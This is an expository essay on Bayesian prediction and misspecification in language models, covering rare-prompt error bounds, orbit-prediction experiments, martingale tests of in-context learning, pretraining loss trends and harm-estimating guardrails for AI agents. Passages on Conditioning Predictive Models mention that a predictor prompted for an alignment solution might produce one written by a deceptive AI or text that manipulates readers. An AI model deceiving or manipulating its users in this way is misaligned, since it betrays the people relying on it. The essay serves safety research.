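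They assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly, which removes sampling error. The model gives several equations for the quantity of interest, and because the model is wrong, there may be no value that satisfies all of them. The pseudo-true value minimizes the weighted sum of squared violations. They find that the posterior for the true quantity concentrates at this value under priors for which the model's errors are negligible and large errors are extremely improbable.

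For example, suppose two methods of measuring the same quantity give 1 and 3, with no sampling error. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is 2. If the prior is flat for the quantity and gives each method's error a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior is centered at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.07. But errors that small make a disagreement of 2 almost impossible. If the prior instead puts 1% of its weight on errors with a standard deviation of 1, the disagreement is so much more probable under this alternative that it gets essentially all of the posterior weight, and the posterior standard deviation rises tenfold, to 0.71.

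Andrews and colleagues prove this in general. Whenever the equations conflict, adding any fixed prior that allows errors of every size, however small its weight, prevents the posterior from concentrating as the original prior's errors shrink to zero. The limiting posterior is the one the added prior would have given by itself. They also construct intervals that, for every prior in a broad class, contain the true value with the stated probability on average over that prior. These intervals widen as the conflict between the equations grows. For the two measurements above, the 95% interval runs from about −10.7 to 14.7.

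Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem still holds, because it concerns a posterior over the models in the class, computed as if one of them were true. Andrews and colleagues consider a posterior over a real quantity, with explicit uncertainty about how wrong the model is. If a predictor computes the first kind of posterior, its certainty about a parameter may be weak evidence about the real quantity the parameter is supposed to represent.

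### Does averaging prevent overconfidence?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that Bayesian prediction has a safety advantage because it protects against overconfidence. Its example has two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which predicts that a proposed action is harmful. Ordinary training can arbitrarily settle on the explanation that predicts no harm. A Bayesian predictor would average their predictions and report a substantial probability of harm.

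The argument is sound if "equally good" means that both explanations gave every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule then never changes their relative weights. Suppose they have equal prior weights, and one puts the probability of harm at 90% while the other puts it at 1%. The predictor then reports 45.5%, which should be enough to stop the action.

But two explanations can also be equally good only on average, like the coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the class contains only these two explanations, and they predict past observations as those coins do. After 10,000 observations, there is a 48% chance that the predictor is more than 99% sure of the explanation that predicts no harm, and so reports a probability of harm below 2%. Bayes' rule then leads to the same kind of arbitrary choice that Bengio and colleagues criticize in ordinary training.

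Averaging also protects against overconfidence when the model class contains the truth. If the true model is drawn from the prior, the posterior predictive is calibrated on average over those draws. If the true model is fixed, Hutter's bound on the total error applies. If the class doesn't contain the true model, the regret bound limits overconfidence only relative to the models in the class, and only in total. The posterior predictive can still be confidently wrong about a particular action, especially if the best model makes the same error.

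Enlarging the class can make the favorable case more likely. If we add the fair coin to the other two with a prior weight of one in a thousand, its posterior weight usually exceeds that of either within about 200 tosses, and the predictions become correct. Bengio and colleagues want a highly expressive family of theories for their predictor, with no limit on length and a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the Bayesian approach depends too much on the choice of theories.

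A larger class can also make things worse if it still lacks the truth, as the regression experiment with 100 features showed. A prior that favors short theories does not rule this out. About 2^L theories take L bits to state, so a prior that halves with every extra bit gives the k-th shortest theory a weight of roughly 1/k, apart from slowly changing factors. Grünwald and Langford's theorem applies to priors that decline this slowly. However, their data were specially constructed, and nobody has shown that a predictor of the proposed kind would meet anything similar.

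## Good average prediction and unusual prompts

Some plans for using language models safely depend on the models' answers to very unusual prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue), even though such prompts contribute almost nothing to a model's expected log loss. The limit argument for trusting those answers is that a good enough predictor must have learned the process that produced its data, so it should be reliable even in situations the data do not include.

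### From predicting text to modeling the world

The argument starts from the fact that text depends on the world. A tide table depends on the moon, so a system that predicted tide tables perfectly would need something equivalent to a model of the moon's motion. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) extends this reasoning to all recorded text. A model whose loss kept falling would, in the limit, have to learn every pattern that language contains, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. On this view, a predictor can learn more than the best author in its dataset knew, up to "the conditional structure of the universe", meaning what tends to happen under which conditions.

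Janus compares this to physics. A learner with unlimited examples from every possible starting condition could find the laws of physics by counting how often each outcome followed each condition. The laws are far shorter than a table of all their consequences, so a learner can use regularities instead of counting. Once it has the right laws, it can simulate any situation, including ones that have never occurred.

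Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) base a safety proposal on this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a model of the world together with a "camera", the procedure that turns the world into training data. A prompt then works like an observation. The model infers which states of the world could have produced it and predicts what else the camera would record. To get help with a hard problem, such as their main example of AI alignment research, a user would prompt the model with evidence that capable people had worked on it for a long time, then read the predicted results. They want the model to predict humans because the AI systems it might otherwise predict could be dangerous.

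Neither work claims that low loss is enough. Janus points out that a few pages of text don't determine most of the process that produced them, and that if the training data cover only some conditions, many candidate laws may fit the data equally well but disagree under other conditions. Hubinger and colleagues write that if we know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, "there is nothing we can safely do with ...", because it could behave arbitrarily outside its training distribution.

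They also describe ways a capable predictor could answer a different question from the intended one. Given the heading of an article dated 2050, it might predict what a present-day author would write under that date. In their informal tests, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. A model could also treat a very unlikely observation as a user's invention and predict the rest of a longer prompt.

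A strange observation may also have a strange explanation. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Similarly, if a complete solution to alignment appeared next year, the most probable explanation might be that a deceptive AI had written it. Even a perfect predictor would have this problem, because the true distribution given a prompt for such a solution would be dangerous to sample from. An imperfect predictor's answers to the prompt may also be very far from the true distribution.

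### Dividing by the probability of the prompt

Let p be the true distribution of documents, q the predictor, and c a prompt. The probability of a document is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence splits into two parts, a fact known as the chain rule:

KL(p, q) = KL(openings) + Σ p(c) · KL( p(·|c), q(·|c) ).

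The first part compares how often p and q produce each opening of a given length. The second adds up the divergences between the continuations, weighted by how often each opening occurs. None of these terms is negative, so the term for a single prompt can't exceed the total. Dividing by p(c) gives

KL( p(·|c), q(·|c) ) ≤ KL(p, q) / p(c).

Suppose the predictor's total divergence is 1 nat per document, which is excellent for a 1,000-token document because it averages a thousandth of a nat per token. But for a prompt that opens one document in a billion, the bound is a billion nats. A system that chose each of the next 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would lose about 11,500 nats, so the bound allows answers far worse than random guessing.

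No proof could improve the bound without further assumptions, because a predictor could be exactly right everywhere except after this prompt, where it guesses at random. Its total divergence would be at most about 0.00001 nats per document, and a test on a million new documents would have about a one in a thousand chance of including the prompt.

Errors after rare prompts can also look sensible. Suppose one document in a million opens by announcing a certain scientific breakthrough and continues honestly, while one in a hundred million opens the same way and then tries to manipulate the reader. Given that opening, the true probability of an honest continuation is 99%. A predictor that swapped the two frequencies would give manipulation a probability of 99%, but this would raise its average loss by less than five millionths of a nat per document.

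If the total divergence is exactly zero, however, the bound is zero for every prompt that has any positive probability. A perfect predictor is right about all of them, however rare, and for these prompts the limit argument goes through. The trouble is that this property doesn't arrive evenly as the predictor improves. For any fixed prompt, the bound does shrink along with the total divergence, but as long as that divergence is positive, some prompts are rare enough to escape. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 nats on the one-in-a-billion prompt would take a total divergence below one ten-billionth of a nat per document. A misspecified model class may contain no model that good. (For prompts of probability zero, even a perfect predictor has no true answer to match.)

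Even when the model class contains the truth, good average prediction doesn't guarantee good prediction on unusual prompts. If the truth has a prior weight of 2 to the power −1000, Hutter's bound limits a Bayesian predictor's total expected divergence to 693 nats. With each document treated as one observation, the bound still allows an expected error above 0.1 nats on a one-in-a-billion prompt for nearly seven trillion documents.

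*The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical study of how initial training prepares models for later training, finds that rare cases a learner has never seen, and may have no information about, can dominate the KL divergence, especially when the prompts are varied. One of its examples concerns a single rare response. If the learner has n training examples, the response is either common enough for the learner to estimate its probability to within a factor of two, or so rare that ignoring it affects only about one case in n. This is reassuring for everyday use of a model, but it doesn't help someone who deliberately asks about the rare case.

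To keep a model from continuing a prompt as fiction or parody, Hubinger and colleagues suggest supplying more observations, such as detailed technical reviews, reliable news coverage and signed endorsements. This should help with a perfect predictor, but with an imperfect one, every added detail makes the prompt rarer and the bound's guarantee weaker. Ten details, each with a probability of one in ten given the ones before, multiply the bound by ten billion.

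### What generalization has to supply

By this measure, almost every prompt is unusual. If new text carries about 2 nats of information per token, a particular 20-token prompt has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. Yet language models routinely handle new prompts well. Janus notes that the vast majority of prompts that lead to coherent text never occur in the training data as openings.

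Part of the explanation is that the same bound applies to sets of prompts. A set's average error, weighting each prompt by its frequency, is at most the total divergence divided by the set's probability. If one document in a hundred opens with a question about cooking, and the total divergence is 1 nat, the average error on such questions is at most 100 nats, or 0.1 nats per token if the answers are 1,000 tokens long. A new cooking question is a typical member of a common set even though the exact string is rare, whereas a prompt meant to elicit better research than humans have ever produced is not typical of any common set.

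Good answers to unusual prompts have to come from how the learner generalizes. Suppose every document opens with one of two words, followed by a series of coin tosses, and one of the words occurs only once in a billion documents. If the model class has a separate coin for each word, a model can be completely wrong about the rare word's coin while barely raising its average loss. If the class has a single coin for both words, any error after the rare word is also an error after the common one, so a low average loss guarantees accuracy after both. This guarantee fails if the two words actually have different coins. The single-coin class is then misspecified, and its best model will be wrong about the rare word's coin with no visible effect on the average loss.

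Reliable answers to unusual prompts require that the real process work the same way in rare cases as in common ones, and that the learner represent it by that shared mechanism. Defenders of the limit argument reply that compression will lead the learner to the shared mechanism, because one mechanism is shorter to describe than a long list of special cases. This is a good reply for a learner with a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. A model that follows the true law except after one prompt needs extra bits to describe the exception, so it starts with less weight. The learner can therefore favor the true law for that prompt without having seen any data about it.

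It is less clear that the reply applies to real networks, because their inductive biases need not favor shorter programs. Also, the shortest good description of the training data may not describe the mechanism that produced the data.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest addressing rarity directly by training the model on documents in order of date. Predicting later text from earlier text would then be a routine part of training. They acknowledge that most of this training might cover only short intervals, so predictions about the distant future would still depend on generalization.

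### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Planetary motion is a convenient test of these ideas because the true mechanism is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The network had 109 million weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

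Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it further on a small number of true forces and having it predict the rest. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the forces, and the network predicted the others poorly.

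They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, to identify the law behind the network's answers. Five samples of the answers produced five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three did not contain the distance. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbor method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times.

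The test allowed for the possible objection that a planet's positions can't reveal the force on it, because the planet's own mass barely affects its path. The network received two true forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a nonsensical law.

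The network was still an excellent predictor of orbits, which is all its training had rewarded. The experiment counts against the idea that accurate prediction gives a model a grasp of the underlying mechanism that it can apply to new questions. It does not establish that the network would be wrong about unusual orbits. (Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with mostly poor results, but much stronger models have since replaced these.)

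In Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello, networks trained on records of games chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. This suggests that the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal moves. A perfect predictor could not do this in general, because two such boards can allow different moves later in the game.

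The networks had still learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves. On a new task, deciding which player had more pieces, a transformer first trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. This supports a weaker version of the limit argument, in which prediction recovers part of the process and makes related tasks easier.

### Ellipses or forces

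Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit result to the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network starts training with no information about which bins are neighbors. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

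They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from their own small errors. They then looked for physical quantities that a linear formula could compute from the networks' internal activity. The results depended on how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, the formula gave the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the gravitational force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

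Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, before Newton explained them by a force. The ellipse is a compact and correct description, so this result partly supports the reply about compression. But the networks with more past positions also made better predictions, so lower loss here went with the ellipse and not with the force. The difference would matter if, for example, a second star passed close by, because the planet would leave its ellipse while the law of gravity would still hold. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a force-based model could work in radically new situations, but they did not test this.

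They were also able to produce a force-based network partly because they already knew the answer. They limited the network to two positions because two are enough under Newton's laws when the time step is short. Every star in their data also had the same mass. If the masses had varied, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would not have been enough to predict the third. Nobody knows which restriction would have the same effect for ordinary text. Even if a quantity can be read from the network, the network may not use it to make predictions.

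Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the division into bins and tried other ways of building in physics. They trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits, far fewer than Vafa and colleagues used, then supplied 32 positions from a new orbit and had the networks generate the next 128. One version was also trained to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared units of the distance from Earth to the Sun), although the network did not use the extra output when generating positions. So training on next positions alone had missed useful structure in these data. The benefit may not be entirely due to physics, because a control version trained to output a non-conserved quantity did much worse on average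 but still beat the angular-momentum version in two of the five runs.

Christou and colleagues also tested unusual orbits. Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a very long ellipse. Only about 1% of orbits in the distribution they used to generate training data have an eccentricity above 0.75. A network that predicted positions relative to the star had an average squared error of 0.20 on typical orbits and 1.63 on orbits with an eccentricity of 0.75, even though the second test was shorter. Rarity may only partly explain the larger error, because a planet on an elongated orbit speeds up sharply near its star, which makes its position harder to predict.

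A further training objective, which encouraged the network's internal representation of each planet to change consistently over time, cut the error on the elongated orbits to 0.76 without additional data. A different version, which took account of the distances and relative motions between bodies, was the most accurate on typical orbits. Its error there was 0.06, less than half that of the version with the consistency objective, but it was less accurate than that version on the elongated orbits.

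## How far language models behave like Bayesian predictors

Theorems about posteriors are relevant to a language model only if its probabilities respond to evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Some language models come fairly close to this on simple tasks when they read a prompt with their weights fixed. But training produces a single fitted network rather than a posterior over networks.

### Why a network would learn to update

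Suppose each training document records 50 tosses of a different coin, and the coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is the posterior predictive probability under a uniform prior. A network that minimizes its loss must therefore output this number, as Li and Teng's argument about mixtures of tasks implies. In-context learning, in which a model infers a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, uses the same ability.

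*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) is an early statement of this view. In its theory, a hidden "concept" governs how each training document unfolds, and the model infers the concept that the examples in a prompt share. But a prompt that lists separate examples contains jumps between them that are improbable under every concept, so it comes from a source outside the run-time class. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still converge to the right answers if each example favors the right concept strongly enough to outweigh the misleading evidence from the jumps.

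The argument describes a network that has reached the minimum loss. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) reports that networks' losses came close to this minimum during training, but only for prompts from the training distribution.

### The martingale test

Nobody can write down the hypotheses that a large language model has about its prompt, so nobody can compute the posterior it ought to have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested a property that every Bayesian predictor has if it treats the order of its observations as irrelevant. This is the martingale property:

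p(next observation = z | data) = p(k-th observation from now = z | data), for every k.

After three heads in four tosses, the coin predictor gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. If the fifth toss is heads, the probability of heads on the sixth will rise to 5/7, and if the fifth is tails, it will fall to 4/7. The average of these, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities for the fifth toss, is 2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 2/3. The probability will therefore change after the fifth toss, but the predictor's expected change is zero.

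Suppose another predictor also gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the fifth toss, but would move to 0.8 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. Its average forecast of heads for the sixth toss is 0.73. If it generated the fifth toss itself and used the result to predict the sixth, its probability of heads would rise on average, even though it had no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucinations". In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The forecast for a patient could then depend on whether the model filled in that patient's result first or last.

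They ran the test on Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. Each model read a list of simulated observations and continued it many times, and the researchers compared statistics of the continuations with those from an exact Bayesian model. The results depended on the task:

- With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model. GPT-4 was the main exception. With continuations of 100 tosses, violations were more frequent.
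- With 100 numbers from a bell curve and continuations of 50, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian model in other settings.
- With 80 patient records in words, each giving a symptom and a diagnosis, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as the prompt grew. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian model's, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt was short. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian model. These models are old now, but the study is still the clearest evidence that a model can learn well in context without doing exact Bayesian inference about interchangeable observations.

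It leaves open whether the models were Bayesian in a looser sense. Any language model defines a probability distribution over whole sequences, so its average prediction for the sixth toss always equals the probability it already gave to that toss. But the probabilities it gives to the fifth and sixth tosses can differ. They would differ for a perfect predictor of human writing too, because people who invent "random" sequences avoid long runs, and a list in a real document may stop being a list of coin tosses. A posterior that includes such hypotheses is still Bayesian, but theorems that assume independent observations don't apply to it.

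### What a violation costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out an exact posterior and ask how much log loss they cost. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q the network's prediction for one ordering of the examples, and q̄ its average prediction over all orderings. Then

average of KL(b, q) over orderings = KL(b, q̄) + J,

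where J is never negative. It is the price of relying on a single ordering. A network whose average divergence from the Bayesian prediction is small can't have large order effects, because J is part of that divergence.

Qwen2.5, an open model, predicted coin tosses nearly as well as an exact Bayesian predictor in tests. After 256 tosses, the 14-billion-parameter version's loss was 0.011 bits per toss higher than the Bayesian's, and the 7-billion-parameter version's was 0.020 higher. The model's predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simpler rule that uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. The difference was largest for short prompts, where the simpler rule gives probability zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

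After 256 tosses, an exact Bayesian loses about 0.003 bits per toss relative to someone who knows the coin's bias, so the network's excess loss of 0.011 bits is large by comparison. The network's total loss of 0.014 bits is what the Bayesian would lose after about 50 tosses, so by this measure the network used roughly a fifth of its data. Some of the loss may be due to Chlon and colleagues' scoring, which mixed 1% of uniform probability into the network's predictions. Their bound also allows two orderings of the same tosses to give probabilities that typically differ by up to 12 percentage points. On a harder task, continuing a list of number pairs related by a noisy linear formula, the smaller network's excess loss was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

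Even networks built for Bayesian prediction fail the martingale test at first. *Position* (2025) examines networks trained only on datasets simulated from a known prior. When these networks were given their own outputs as input, their predictions narrowed slightly on average for the first few steps and then stabilized.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to one question. If the property holds, the answer probabilities converge, and the spread of their possible limits measures the model's uncertainty. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to changes of belief during reasoning. The direction of a Bayesian's next update can't be predicted from its starting belief. If a model tends to end higher when it starts at 70% and lower when it starts at 30%, its reasoning is entrenching its initial view.

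### Tasks that training did not include

The tests with coins and number lists compare a network with a Bayesian predictor whose model class contains the true distribution. For a task outside the class, misspecification theory describes what an exact posterior would do, but a network may behave differently.

Suppose all the coins in training have biases between 0.4 and 0.6, and the prompt comes from a coin with a bias of 0.9. A Bayesian with the training prior would settle on 0.6 and lose 0.23 nats more per toss than if it predicted 0.9. A network that had learned to copy the observed frequency of heads would soon predict about 0.9, so it would predict better than the Bayesian despite being a worse approximation to the posterior.

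In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the tasks are linear formulas whose coefficients correspond to points on a sphere, and training covers only a cap around one pole. An exact Bayesian whose prior matches the training distribution can never infer a formula outside the cap. Networks trained on caps reaching less than about 120 degrees from the pole did well only on tasks inside the cap. Networks trained on wider caps also handled tasks outside it, and did better there than the exact Bayesian. However, when the prompt contained few examples, the narrowly trained networks beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear formula.

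So a network that departs from Bayes' rule can escape a limitation of its training prior, but it is not guaranteed to. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on tasks of this kind. Training on more varied tasks can reduce or increase the error, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks.

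The positive theorems cover milder changes. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a transformer trained on tasks of mixed difficulty learns new tasks at the best possible rate. This holds even if the test tasks have a different distribution, as long as the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions stays below a fixed limit. The theorem therefore allows rare tasks to become more common, but it doesn't cover tests that include kinds of tasks that never occur in training, because the divergence is then infinite.

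Nobody knows where the boundary lies for a frontier language model. Its training text includes so many kinds of tasks that a new prompt may be a combination of familiar ones, and the experiments with wide caps suggest that variety helps. But evidence that a model acts as a posterior on coin flips is not enough to support an argument that requires it to do so on unprecedented prompts.

### One fitted network

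Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the network's parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the log loss on a batch of text. It produces one network, with no record of the others that would have fitted the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment of training would instead keep a posterior over every possible setting of the parameters.

Part of the KL-closest result applies to language models. With enough data, the average log loss in training approaches the expected log loss, and the network that minimizes the expected loss is the KL-closest model. A perfect optimizer would therefore find the model on which the posterior usually concentrates. Real optimizers stop short of the minimum, and the network they reach depends on the random initial weights and the order of the data. The regret bound does not apply, because its proof needs a mixture that keeps some weight on every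 competitor.

A network can be uncertain about its context without having a posterior over its weights. The coin network has only one setting of its weights, yet it represents uncertainty about the coin through the probabilities it computes as it reads. However, it has no way to represent that another network, equally good on the training data, would have given a different answer to the current prompt.

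An exact posterior over weights would not necessarily be the best predictor either. It can settle on one model when a mixture would predict better, as with the coins of 0.3 and 0.8. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) describes this as favoring a single generalist over a group of complementary specialists.

For example, suppose that every document contains ten tosses of one coin, with a bias of 0.1 in half the documents and 0.9 in the rest. Each model in the class applies a single bias to all documents. Both the posterior and gradient descent settle on 0.5, which gives a loss of 6.9 nats per document. An equal mixture of the 0.1 and 0.9 models has a loss of only about 3.9 nats, because the first few tosses are usually enough to identify the coin. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues study the same problem in the later stages of training, where developers fit one set of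 weights to examples that conflict with one another.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

A language model's expected log loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the model from the true distribution. Researchers can measure the total but not the two parts, because separating them requires the true probabilities. Most long passages occur only once, so nobody can observe how often each continuation follows.

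Scaling laws offer an indirect estimate. These are formulas fitted to the losses of many networks, usually of the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants chosen to fit. The last two terms are the reducible loss, which shrinks as networks and datasets grow. E is the irreducible loss, and a common reading is that it equals the entropy of the text.

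The estimate of E depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated it at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed much of the same data from the first paper's plots and got 1.82. For DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the first fit implies a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token and the second about 0.16. Even a perfect estimate of E would give only the loss that one type of network and training method approaches as weights and data increase. A better method might reach a lower loss, so E could still exceed the entropy.

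*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes OpenAI's record of its models' log-perplexity and proposes that AI developers use this measure to inform shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines log-perplexity as the average log loss per token, in nats. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

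If one model scores 0.15 nats per token better than GPT-4 on the same text, then at least that much of GPT-4's loss was avoidable. That is 150 nats over a file of 1,000 tokens. For a prompt that opens one file in a hundred, dividing by the prompt's probability gives a bound of 15,000 nats, which is more than the loss from random guessing. The bound therefore does not usefully constrain GPT-4's answers even to fairly common prompts.

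Some of this gap came from imperfect optimization and limited data rather than misspecification. For example, no 2023 model could have learned facts about newer software. The size of current models' avoidable loss is unknown, but part of it has the same causes. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so OpenAI evidently does not think 0.76 is close to the floor.

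The loss is now falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time.

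The sharp bend in OpenAI's curve has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the chart may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. If newer models divide the same file into fewer tokens, their loss per token is higher for the same total loss, which would hide some of the progress in between.

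The test set also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. A good fit to one kind of text need not carry over to another, so Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code. But Ivanov (2026) compared the base models behind 19 open reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* and found that their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated. The trend on code is therefore probably a fair guide to the trend on text in general, but it gives no information about the error on a particular kind of rare prompt.

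### After pretraining

The networks in these charts differ from the ones that people use, which developers train further by reinforcement learning after pretraining them on text. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Kaplan describes this stage as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless.

Much of the recent progress has come without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Ivanov estimates that open reasoning models with a fixed pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall.

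Reinforcement learning also removes the reason to expect a posterior. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns those same probabilities. If the model instead gets one point for each correct answer, it averages 0.52 points by answering in those proportions and 0.60 by always choosing A. Training for reward therefore pushes its probability for A toward 100%, which no longer reflects the strength of the evidence. The model may still represent its uncertainty internally or express it in words if asked, but the theorem about minimizing log loss no longer guarantees this. In Falck and colleagues' coin experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the martingale property less well than the larger GPT-3, and the researchers suggest that training to follow instructions may be the reason.

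Reward also affects how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, so the guessing rate alone doesn't show whether the model is misspecified. Even a perfectly calibrated model would guess every time if wrong answers were penalized no more than blanks. Never answering would eliminate guessing, even in a badly misspecified model.

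## Safety guarantees that consult every plausible model

Averaging the predictions of several theories can understate a risk. Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and respectively give a proposed action a 0.1%, 50% and 100% chance of causing harm. The average is about 5.6%, but if the second theory is true, the risk is 50%, almost nine times the average. Several safety proposals therefore rely on the most cautious theory that the data still support. Their guarantees all assume that the true theory is in the class, so that it keeps some posterior weight and a search over the well-supported theories will include it.

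### A bound for independent data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to a guardrail, a check that rejects an agent's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can go wrong, but the real risk can't exceed the highest estimate from any member. Almost any action will be disastrous according to some theory, so the guardrail also has to account for how well the data support each one.

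Their first rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.045 and 0.01, so the rule picks the second theory and estimates the risk at 50%.

The proof is short. Let w* and h* be the true theory's weight and probability of harm, and let w and h be those of the theory that the rule picks. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

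w* · h ≥ w · h ≥ w* · h*.

The first step holds because w* is at least w, and the second because the rule picked the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*. If the observations are independent and a countable class of distinct theories contains the truth, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. Eventually the true theory always has the largest posterior weight, and from then on the reported risk is never below the true risk.

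This guarantee holds for every action, however unusual, because it comes from having identified the true theory, which is right about rare cases too. The earlier bounds based on average log loss became weaker as prompts became rarer. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, however. If the third theory in the example is true, the rule's estimate of 50% is too low, and the theorem allows such errors early on.

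### A bound for any data

Without independence, the true theory may never receive the most weight, because a rival might make all the same predictions from some point on. But the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall very far.

Suppose the next observation z has probability μ(z) under the true theory and ξ(z) under the posterior mixture of all the theories. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by μ(z)/ξ(z), so it multiplies the reciprocal of that weight by ξ(z)/μ(z). The expected value of this factor, when the true theory generates the data, is

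Σ μ(z) · ξ(z)/μ(z) = Σ ξ(z) ≤ 1,

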